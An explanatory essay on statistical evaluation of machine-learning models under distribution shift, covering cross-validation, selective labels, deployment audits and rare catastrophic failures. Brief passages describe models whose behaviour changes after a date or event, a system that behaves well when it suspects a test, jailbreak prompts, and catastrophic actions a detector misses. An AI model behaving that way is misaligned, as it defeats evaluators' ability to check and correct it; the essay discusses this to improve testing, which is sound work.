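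For some decisions, an evaluator only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) designed *Suitability Filter* for this purpose. The developer sets aside labelled cases from the test distribution and uses them to train a simple model that predicts whether the classifier is right. This model uses 12 features of the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two leading answers. The filter averages these predictions over the test set and over a batch of deployment inputs, then compares the two averages with a statistical test. The test assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, and the result is "inconclusive" if the data do not give enough evidence against this.

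Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images of land use, with the margin set to zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower on the new images than on the test set, and the filter passed none of those classifiers. It did pass some whose accuracy had fallen by less.

However, the filter's formal guarantee holds only if its predictions are also calibrated on deployment data, which nobody can check without labels. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest that model owners periodically label a small sample of users' data and adjust the permitted drop in accuracy. For example, if the filter overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test set and by 4 points in deployment, a permitted drop of 5 points should become 5 + 1 − 4 = 2. Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift.

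None of these methods can detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as with the parcel emails that became fraudulent. A spam filter that used to pass these emails correctly will still pass them with the same confidence. A second filter trained on the same old emails will still agree with it, and the 12 output features will not change, so the estimated accuracy will stay the same while the real accuracy falls.

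A partial change can have the same effect. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which one feature completely determines the label in the historical data. In deployment, some labels become uncertain, and their uncertainty depends on a second feature that used to be irrelevant. A model can fit the historical data perfectly while ignoring the second feature, so its confidence will stay high on cases it can no longer predict well.

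### When past decisions determine who has a label

Past decisions can also determine which cases have labels. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have chest pain, and doctors order a heart test for 80% of those patients and 20% of the others. A model that predicts the test result is wrong for 10% of patients with chest pain and 30% of the others, so its error over all patients is 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 with chest pain and 100 without it will have a test result. The model's error among these 500 is (40 + 30)/500 = 14%.

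Weighting can also correct this bias. Each labelled patient should count for 1 divided by the probability that such a patient is tested, which is 1.25 for patients with chest pain and 5 for the others. The weighted error is then (40 × 1.25 + 30 × 5)/1,000 = 20%. If the model will be used at another hospital with a different mix of patients, the evaluator also multiplies each patient's weight by the importance weight. Ulichney and Coston prove that the two weights together give the correct deployment risk under their assumptions.

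Direct weighting can be imprecise, and errors in the estimated weights bias the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine weighting with a second model that predicts the expected loss from a patient's recorded features. They average the predicted losses over the new hospital's patients, then use the weighted labelled cases to correct for prediction errors. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the loss predictions and the errors in the weights. If both are off by 10%, for example, the remaining bias is on the order of 1%.

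They tested the estimator on records from a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and made older patients more likely to have a bad outcome and less likely to have a label. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the change of hospital left a bias that grew as labelling depended more on patients' features, and correcting only for selective labels also left a bias. On a measure that counts both bias and chance variation, the combined estimator had a smaller advantage. Correcting for one problem alone did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to identify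 a best method.

Ulichney and Coston also applied the method to four real laboratory outcomes. In some cases its error estimate was much higher than the one from the original hospital's data, but they couldn't check which was right because the untested patients had no results.

All of this assumes that the records contain everything that affects both the decision to test and the outcome. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell, but not record that impression. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor like this, every estimator they tried became more biased as the factor's influence grew. The same happened when they changed how the outcome depended on the input.

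### Labelling a random sample of deployment cases

To avoid these assumptions, the evaluator can label a random sample of the cases the model receives in deployment. These cases are independent draws from Q, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the deployment risk, with the same margin of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases.

The guarantee holds whatever data the developers used to train the model, because the labelled sample comes from deployment. Training on data that resemble deployment does make a good result more likely.

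A random deployment sample can also require fewer labelled cases than reweighting. In the example with common and unusual cases, about 90 labelled deployment cases would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 reweighted test cases. The deployment estimate would also remain valid if the relation between inputs and labels had changed since the test.

This approach works only if someone can find the right answer for any case in the sample. A lender, for example, would have to make some loans it would normally refuse, because otherwise it would again face the problem of selective labels. When answers are long or technical, a reviewer might find it easier to judge the model's answer and reasons than to work out an answer independently. But a wrong answer with persuasive reasons could pass this check, so the audit may underestimate the model's error.

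The people affected must also be able to tolerate failures during the audit, because the model is already in use. Such failures may be acceptable in film recommendations but not in a system where one mistake could kill someone. Developers can reduce the harm by running the model on live inputs while people still make the decisions. Even then, a clean audit doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose auditors check N answers, the model then gives another 10N, and each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous. The auditors have about a 90% chance of finding no disastrous answers, and the chance of at least one afterwards is about 63%.

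Finally, the sample has to represent the period the evaluator's claim covers. A random sample from March supports a claim about March, and extending that claim to July assumes that July's cases and the model's behaviour on them will be similar. A model whose answers depend on the date, or on whether some public event has happened, could pass every check made before the date or event that changes its answers. Auditors should also wait until the model has answered before choosing which cases to check, so that its answers can't depend on the choice.

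Evaluators need many more labelled cases when they want a separate guarantee for each group of cases. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many they need for selective prediction, in which a model answers only when a score suggests its answer is reliable. If evaluators want to certify that at least 90% of the answers given are right, and the true figure is 95%, they need 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying one group, and 450 per group to certify 50 groups at once. If the true figure is 91%, they need 13,407 per group.

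### Repair and monitoring after a shift

Priye and colleagues also tested how well a selective predictor can recover after a shift. Their models sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted, and the target was to be correct on 90% of the requests the models accepted. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the available categories. When the researchers raised the share of these requests to 30%, a threshold set on the old mix gave only 75.3% correct answers.

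This was a label shift, so reweighting could correct for it. With the exact frequencies, accuracy on accepted requests rose to 93.5%, but the models accepted only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, they accepted 68.7%, but accuracy was 86.7%, still below the target.

The researchers then changed how outcomes relate to inputs by turning some confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting can't help here because the input frequencies have not changed. When they changed 5% of these answers, they used new labels to set a threshold that restored accuracy to 91.3%, with the models accepting 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed the certification test, so the models accepted no requests.

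These repairs require someone to notice the shift. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for changes at regular intervals. It detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Monitoring is slow because detecting a rise in error can take many labelled cases. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, and its owner wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A single test needs about 540 labelled cases. If the owner labels 5% of the traffic, the model will have handled about 10,800 cases by the time that many are labelled, and made about 270 more errors than it would have at the old rate. Checking repeatedly requires stricter tests to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, and therefore more labels.

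The calculation also assumes that labels arrive immediately. As Leest and colleagues note, a company may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it, and a loan may not default until months after the lender approved it. If labels take six months to arrive, even a lender that checks every loan measures how well its model worked six months ago.

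## What k-fold cross-validation estimates

The corrections in the previous section all need some data from deployment. Before release, developers often have only the dataset they collected for training, and many estimate the model's error by k-fold cross-validation. How well that estimate predicts error in deployment depends on which model it describes and on how the developers divide the cases into k parts, called folds.

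### The released model is not one of the tested models

With 1,000 cases and ten folds, each of the ten tested models learns from 900 cases. Developers then usually train a final model on all 1,000 cases and release it without testing it.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) distinguishes two quantities that the score might estimate. One is the risk of the final model. The other is the average risk of the models that the same training procedure would produce from new datasets of the same size, drawn from the same distribution P. A hospital about to use a model needs the first, while a researcher comparing training procedures may prefer the second.

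For linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, the cross-validation score is provably a better estimate of the average risk of models fitted to different training sets of the same size than of the final model's own risk. The proof assumes that the true relation is linear, the label noise is normally distributed with constant variance, and the loss is the squared error.

1. The final model's risk depends on the training data only through its fitted coefficients.
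2. If someone adds a linear function of the inputs to every label, the predictions in every fold change by the same amount as the labels, so the cross-validation score stays the same. For given inputs, the score therefore depends only on the final model's residuals, which are the gaps between the labels and its predictions.
3. For given inputs, the coefficients and the residuals are independent.

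So if chance noise in the labels has made the final model worse than usual, the cross-validation score will be no worse on average. The same proof covers developers who test a model on one held-out part and then retrain it on all the data, but not those who release the model they tested. The distinction matters less with plenty of data, because the training procedure tends to return nearly the same model from every dataset.

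Huang (2026) points out in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction* that the k-fold score directly estimates the average risk of the k models trained during cross-validation. This average can be close to the final model's overall risk but further from its risk on each class. In Huang's simplest simulation, a classifier flags a case if one measurement exceeds a threshold. If we think of it as a medical test, the measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for healthy people and on 1 for patients, and the rate of missed patients counts three times as much as the rate of false alarms.

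The best threshold is about −0.6, which flags 73% of healthy people and misses 5.5% of patients. A threshold of −0.4 flags 66% of healthy people and misses 8.1% of patients. Moving from −0.6 to −0.4 raises the weighted error by only about 0.2 percentage points but lowers the false-alarm rate by 7 points. If the k models' thresholds differ slightly from the final model's, their average error will therefore be close to the final model's overall, but may be wrong for each class.

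Huang also simulated classifiers with three measurements, trained on 400 people from each class. The cross-validation estimate of the overall error was off by 1.0 point on average, compared with 1.7 points for the error on the training data. For healthy people alone, the cross-validation estimate was off by 2.9 points and the training error by 2.4. The thresholds in these classifiers minimise the weighted error on the training data, and Huang's theory covers only classifiers fitted this way. But evaluators who need a particular model's false-alarm rate have reason to test that model directly.

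### The spread across folds understates the uncertainty

The k fold scores are not independent, although developers often treat them as if they were when they calculate a standard error from the spread of the scores. With ten folds, any two of the models share eight of their nine training folds, and every test case is also a training case for the other nine models.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the score's variance is unbiased for every distribution. In the conference version of the paper, Bengio and Grandvalet divide the variance into three parts. With n cases in folds of m cases each:

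variance of the score = σ²/n + a × (m − 1)/n + b × (n − m)/n

Here σ² is the variance of the loss on one case, a is the covariance between the losses on two cases in the same fold, and b is the covariance between the losses on two cases in different folds.

Even a small covariance matters because there are so many pairs of cases. Suppose there are 100 cases in ten folds, σ² is 1, and both a and b are 0.01. The variance of the score is then 0.0100 + 0.0009 + 0.0090 = 0.0199. The usual calculation from the spread of the fold scores gives 0.0099 on average, about half the true value. The average shortfall is always b, because anything that shifts all the fold scores equally leaves their spread unchanged.

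The evaluator can't simply estimate b and add it back. The data on b are products of losses from different folds, and the expected value of each product is b plus the square of the mean loss. To cancel the squared mean, the evaluator would have to combine products with weights that add up to zero. But the weights in the formula, 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, add up to 1. Repeating the procedure with new random folds doesn't solve this, because it reuses the same cases.

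In simulations with outliers, Bengio and Grandvalet found that b contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, even with up to 20 training cases for each parameter. Bates and colleagues simulated a harder problem with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the label. The intervals they calculated from the variation in loss between cases should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but missed it 31% of the time. To reach 10%, the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, divides the data in a more elaborate way to estimate the variance, and it gave roughly correct intervals in many of their examples.

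### Random folds put related cases on both sides

Datasets often contain groups of related cases, such as several scans of one patient, readings from the same week, or texts from one source. If developers assign cases to folds at random, they split these groups across folds, so every model is tested on cases related to its training cases.

Suppose a dataset has 20 photographs of each patient. With ten random folds, when the model is tested on one photograph, about 17 of that patient's other 19 will be in the training data. A model that recognises the patient's skin could recall the diagnosis without learning anything about the disease. The score would fairly estimate performance on new photographs of the same patients, but a clinic probably wants to use the model on new patients.

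Developers can instead hold out whole groups, which is called blocked cross-validation. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, illustrates the choice with a model that predicts students' marks. Leaving out one student at a time tests how well the model predicts marks for new students at schools in the training data. Leaving out one school at a time tests how well it predicts marks at new schools. Holding out marks at random mixes these two tasks in proportions that depend on how the data were collected.

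For data collected over time, the usual method is to train on earlier cases and test on later ones. A developer might train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August. Keevers notes that some evaluators leave a gap between the training and test periods, because neighbouring observations tend to be alike. For maps, developers can hold out whole regions.

| What each fold holds out | What the score estimates |
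|---|---|
| Random cases | Performance on new cases from the same patients, periods and places |
| Whole patients | Performance on new patients at the same hospitals |
| Whole hospitals | Performance at new hospitals like those in the dataset |
| Later periods | Performance soon after training, if change continues as before |
| Whole regions | Performance in places away from the training data |

Blocked folds have two drawbacks. If a dataset comes from five hospitals and each fold holds out one, each model trains on only four, so it may do worse than a final model trained on all five. The evaluator also has only five hospital scores for judging how the score at a sixth might differ, no matter how many patients each hospital supplied.

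### Holding out whole datasets of malicious prompts

In a 2026 workshop paper, Fomin, of the security firm Zenity, compared random and blocked folds for the malicious-prompt classifiers described in the first section. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some prompts asked for harmful content or tried to bypass a language model's safety training, and others hid instructions in material such as emails. The classifiers were linear and took a language model's internal activations as inputs. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

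The measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every malicious prompt scores higher than every harmless one.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the results were:

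| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five random folds | 0.996 |
| Official test sets from datasets also used in training | 0.997 |
| Whole datasets held out | 0.912 |

The classifier put 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order with random folds and 8.8% with whole datasets held out. AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165 for the four language models that Fomin studied in full.

These averages cover very different results. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% when Fomin held out the whole dataset, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of prompts, so small gaps may be due to sampling. Across all 17 held-out datasets, accuracy ranged from 43% to nearly 100%, so the average of 81% would be a poor forecast for the next dataset.

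Some of the drop in AUC could come from how Fomin calculated it. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so they have no AUC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers. A score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for different classifiers, so pooling can put pairs of malicious and harmless examples in the wrong order even if each classifier works well separately. Accuracy also fell on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, so the problem is real.

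Their cause is less certain. Fomin found features that seemed to act as shortcuts, but removing 14 of them hardly changed the AUC. Holding out a dataset may also remove most examples of one kind of attack from the training data. The held-out score will be too low if the final classifier is trained on all the datasets and then used only on similar attacks, but it may be too high if attackers change their methods to avoid detection.

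### Holding out phones and people in a mine

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, studied a model that locates a person in a mine. Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, but ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place, and a smartphone can measure the distortion. Two people walked through an old silver mine in Germany with three phones. The model had to recognise 95 classes, most of them a combination of a numbered marker and a walking direction.

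The researchers measured macro-averaged precision. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. They averaged it over all classes, counting precision as zero for any class the model never predicted.

They trained 112 configurations of the model, varying settings such as the inputs and network size, and tested each in three ways. The median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when both the person and the phone were new. The random split overstated a configuration's precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person.

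Overlapping data explain part of this. The model receives short windows of readings. In one setting, each window has 700 readings and starts one reading later than the one before, so neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their readings. A random split therefore places near-copies of most test windows in the training data. When the researchers started a new window every 100 readings instead of every two, precision on the random split fell by a median of 0.26. Wider spacing also produces fewer windows, so some of that fall may be due to the smaller training set.

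The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to choose. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two tests rank the configurations in the same order, −1 if they rank them in reverse order, and 0 if the rankings have no consistent relation. Across all 112 configurations, the correlation between the random split and the other tests was about 0.3, but it was close to zero without the 16 configurations that used only magnetic field strength and failed in every test. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlation was −0.56 for a new phone and −0.65 for a new person, so configurations with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on these harder tests.

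One reason is that some inputs helped only under conditions that the training data covered. Adding the phone's orientation to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by a median of 0.17 on the random split but lowered it by 0.09 on a new phone.

Platte and colleagues used a single random split, but random folds would distribute the overlapping windows in the same way. The size of the gap generalizes less well because the silver mine data came from only two people, so the figure of 0.41 depends on how their recordings differed. In a second mine, the best precision also fell, from 0.999 on the random split to 0.826 on a new phone and 0.611 for a new person.

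### Whether better folds are enough

Keevers argues that cross-validation cannot be a universal validation method. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches. Its estimates closely matched official American figures in 2007 but were wrong about the timing and intensity of flu activity between 2009 and 2012. The exact cause is unclear, but Google kept changing its search engine, and people's search habits may also have changed.

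In another example, a model predicts income from a dataset that includes only men. Every fold contains only men, so no division of the data can show how well the model predicts women's income. Keevers also describes trading strategies that look profitable on past prices but would have moved those prices if anyone had used them. When experts disagree about the correct labels, as they may with a psychiatric diagnosis, a high score shows only that the model's predictions match the labels in the dataset.

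The defence of cross-validation is that developers can choose folds that imitate deployment. Keevers accepts this in part, and recommends grouped and time-ordered folds for data with a known structure. The prompt and mine studies support the defence, since their blocked tests used no new data yet revealed large errors that the random tests had missed. But Keevers points out that someone must first identify the relevant structure. Fomin could hold out whole sources because the collection recorded where each prompt came from. Without that record, the same test would have been much harder to run.

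Better folds therefore resolve Keevers's objection about related cases, but they can't add the women missing from the data or determine which labels are correct. His stronger claim holds for cross-validation used alone, and he recommends adding expert review, better data collection and monitoring after release.

Holding out more data can also make a test too hard, though ecologists have disagreed about whether this happens with maps. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton et al., 2020) describes a model trained to predict forest biomass in central Africa using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. With a random split, the model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. When the researchers spatially separated the test and training data, it explained almost none.

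In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux and colleagues (2021) report a biomass-mapping experiment in which ordinary cross-validation came closer to the map's true accuracy than spatial cross-validation did. When the sampled places were strongly clustered, ordinary cross-validation performed poorly, but spatial cross-validation did worse. They recommend checking a map at randomly chosen points across the area it covers, which corresponds to labelling a random sample of deployment cases.

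Both results make sense if the evaluators want to know different things. Suppose surveyors measure plots on a grid 10 km apart, and a model fills in the map between them. Every point on the map is then within about 7 km of a plot. Random folds mostly test the model about 10 km from the nearest training plot, which is slightly harder than its real task. If the evaluator holds out squares 200 km wide, most test plots will be tens of kilometres from any training plot, and the score will probably be too pessimistic for this map. That score would be more informative about a neighbouring country with no plots.

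If the plots are all in a few accessible forests, cross-validation with random folds will underestimate the model's error in the forests between them. The evaluator should therefore check whether deployment cases are farther from the training data than the test cases are. The same check applies to hospitals and periods, although it is harder to say how far apart two hospitals are.

### Folds contain only the shifts already in the dataset

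A dataset from ten hospitals can show how differences among those hospitals affect a model's performance. If they all use the same scanner, no choice of folds will show how the model performs with a different one. Time-ordered folds can likewise test a model only on changes that occurred before the data ended. No choice of folds can reveal a failure too rare to have occurred in the data.

Platte and colleagues checked their models against a later change by returning to the silver mine 34 months after the first recordings, with a newer phone and the person whose recordings they had held out. With the best set of inputs, median precision was 0.42 on the 42 classes they could still reach, compared with 0.66 on that person's original recordings across all 95 classes. The figures are not fully comparable, because the later test covered fewer classes and the researchers had to reconstruct the positions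 of the original markers, which were gone. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from shifted labels. They estimate that changes in the magnetic readings account for at most 23 points of loss. No division of the original recordings could have tested the newer phone, because it was not yet on sale when the researchers made them.

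## Rare events that carry most of the risk

A failure that is too rare to appear in a dataset can still account for almost all of a model's risk if it does enough harm. In an invented example, a model recommends drug doses. In 2% of cases it makes an ordinary error, such as a dose that is slightly too low, which costs 1 unit. In 1 case in 100,000 it recommends a fatal dose, which costs 1,000,000 units. The model's risk, its expected loss per case, is:

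0.02 × 1 + 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10.02

Fatal doses contribute 10 of the 10.02 units.

A test set of 10,000 independent cases has about a 90% chance of containing no fatal dose. The test error is then about 0.02, which is 500 times lower than the true value of 10.02. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 0.017 to 0.023, excludes the true value because the losses in such a test set hardly vary. If the test set contains one fatal dose, the test error is about 100, which is ten times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, since it averages 10.02 over repeated tests, but no single test of this size can give a result near 10.

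The developers would need about 10 million cases, enough to include about 100 fatal doses, to reduce the typical chance error to 10% of the risk. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help, because its margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. For 10,000 cases, the margin of 1.4 percentage points becomes about 14,000 units.

Ten-fold cross-validation tests the same 10,000 cases once each. If the ten models fail as often as the final one, there is again about a 90% chance that none of them recommends a fatal dose. Stratified folds, which each contain about the same share of every label, spread rare cases evenly but add no new ones. If a single fatal dose does occur, one fold will have an average loss of about 1,000 and the other nine about 0.02.

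### The rule of three

A test without failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 cases without a fatal dose, the developers can therefore claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. That limit is 30 times the true rate and allows a risk of about 300 units. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, they need 300,000 cases without a fatal dose, or about 474,000 cases in total if one fatal dose occurs.

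A model can also fail this test when the claim is true. If its failure rate is only just below 1 in 100,000, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300,000 cases without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. To demonstrate a low failure rate by testing alone, developers need either a model that is much safer than they claim or a much longer test.

### Safety-critical software and driving

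Engineers met this limit long before machine learning was common. Civil aviation engineers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running on 1,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish rates this low. They also examined a common way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system fails only if the versions fail together. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent and each lasts an hour, both versions will be failing in about one hour in 10 billion. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from a situation that both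 teams misunderstood, both will be failing in about one hour in 100 million, which is a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, because that would also take an enormous amount of testing.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). Under this assumption, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. A much more confident forecast needs strong evidence beyond the failure-free record, such as a proof that part of the program is correct.

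Uesato and colleagues imagine a car manufacturer that decides one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth releasing only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic, the manufacturer needs about 300 million test miles without such an accident.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) starts from the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the automated cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate.

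A large fleet in commercial service can cover these distances much faster than 100 test cars. Even so, 100 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the rate for human drivers.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Suppose human drivers have one airbag crash per million miles, and an automated fleet has 30 in 100 million miles instead of the expected 100. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But to conclude that the fleet also causes fewer deaths, the company must assume that its airbag crashes are about as likely to kill someone as those of human drivers. That assumption could be wrong because an automated system could avoid most ordinary collisions and still fail in an unusual way at high speed.

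All these mileage figures also assume that the car stays the same. If engineers change the software after 200 million miles, those miles count towards the new version only if the change introduced no new failures.

### A small shift towards dangerous cases

So far we have assumed that the deployment distribution Q is the same as the test distribution P. Rare, severe failures also make risk very sensitive to differences between the two.

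Suppose all the fatal doses go to patients who take a particular combination of drugs. These patients make up 1 in 1,000 of the cases under P, and the model recommends a fatal dose for 1% of them. If it behaves the same way in deployment, the risk depends on how common they are there:

| Share of patients on the combination | Fatal doses per million cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as in the test) | 10 | 10.02 |
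| 0.2% | 20 | 20.02 |
| 1% | 100 | 100.02 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000.02 |

Moving one patient in 1,000 into the dangerous group nearly doubles the risk, although the total variation distance between P and Q is only 0.001. If the group makes up 1% of patients, the risk is ten times as high, but the overall error rate rises only from 2.001% to 2.01%, so someone who monitored only that rate would hardly notice.

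A test on P that finds no failures loses much of its value after such a shift. A test set of 300,000 cases would contain about 300 patients on the combination. If the model made no fatal recommendation for any of them, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the rate within this group. If patients on the combination made up 1% of cases in deployment, the developers could guarantee only that such failures occur in at most 1 in 10,000 cases, which is ten times the limit that the test supported for P.

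The shift can be much larger if somebody chooses the inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a language model's safety training. A prompt that almost never occurs in ordinary use can become common once someone discovers it works.

### Searching for failures and reweighting them

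If developers know which cases are dangerous, they can include more of them in the test set. In the dosing example, they could collect 10,000 patients on the dangerous combination. About 100 of them would get a fatal recommendation, for an estimated rate of 1% within the group. Multiplying by the group's share of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000 overall. The typical chance error is about 10% of the estimate. Sampling patients at random would take 10 million patients to reach the same precision.

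This is importance weighting again, except that the developers deliberately test on a harder distribution and weight the results back to P.

Targeted testing works only if the testers know where the failures are. Suppose their list omits a second drug combination that is just as rare and dangerous as the first. If they use half of the 10,000 tests on the first combination and half on randomly chosen patients, they have about a 95% chance of seeing no fatal dose from the second, and their estimate of the fatal dose rate will probably be half the true rate.

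Uesato and colleagues developed a way to learn where the failures are. They studied agents, programs that drove a simulated racing car or kept a simulated human figure standing. A failure meant hitting a wall or falling over. One typical version of the standing agent failed once in 110,000 runs. The chance of seeing no failure in 110,000 random test runs is about 37%. It is 13.5% in 220,000 runs and still about 6.5% in 300,000, which is more runs than the agent's entire training.

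The finished agents failed too rarely to learn from, so the researchers trained a neural network on records from earlier in the agents' training, when they failed more often. The network predicted from the starting conditions whether an agent would fail. To find a failure of the finished standing agent, the researchers drew 10,000 starting poses at random, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with new poses until the agent fell. The typical search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For the driving agent, it took 5 instead of 1,000.

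One failure isn't enough to estimate how common failures are. To estimate the rate, the researchers drew starting conditions at random but ran each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. They would run a starting condition with a 4% predicted chance one time in five, and one with a 0.01% predicted chance one time in 100. They then weighted each failure by 1 divided by the probability of running its starting condition, so a failure in the second case counted 20 times as much as one in the first.

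This method needed 750 driving episodes for its estimate to be within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the standing agent, it needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000.

The weighted method can also help developers choose between models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Using the weighted method led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would give on average. Taking the newest version would not have worked either, because it was not the most reliable.

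The method's main assumption is that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. The researchers also tested a simpler method, which reran the starting poses that had caused falls in training. It was usually faster than random testing, but it found no failures in one agent that had learned to handle all of those poses and still failed on others. The neural network can generalise to new poses, but if it gives a low score to a kind of start on which the agent fails, the search will rarely test it. The estimated failure rate is then correct on average over many repetitions but usually too low in any one of them.

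Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can turn up ones too rare to matter, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. A simulated figure can fall over thousands of times without harm, but an AI system with access to real computers might do damage during testing.

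### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

A failure can be so rare that no practical search finds an example. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such failures from a network's internal workings instead. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Developers could estimate this probability by measuring how often each feature is active on ordinary inputs, without seeing a catastrophe.

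The answer depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If the same inputs activate all 20 features, the probability is 1 in 100. The center gives an example of how easily an analysis can miss such a connection. The first layer of a network calculates a complicated yes/no function of its input and passes on the result. The second layer calculates the same function and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. But an analysis that goes through the network layer by layer and cannot follow the function will treat the results as two independent coin tosses and estimate that they agree half the time.

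Accurate estimates for every possible network are probably out of reach, because the general problem is at least as hard as some famous problems with no known efficient solution. The center hopes for estimates that are good enough to recognise a system that would cause harm deliberately. Such a system might behave well whenever it suspects a test, but it would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophe on test inputs should be higher than a harmless system's. Estimating that probability requires a detector for catastrophic actions. If the system knows of a catastrophic action that the detector will never recognise, its estimated risk could be as low as a harmless system's.

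The approach had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments when the center described it. Wu and Hilton, who work there, then published a comparison on three small language models. They tested how well each method could estimate how often a model, given random strings of a certain type, such as fragments of computer code, would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Each estimation method could use only about 65,500 runs.

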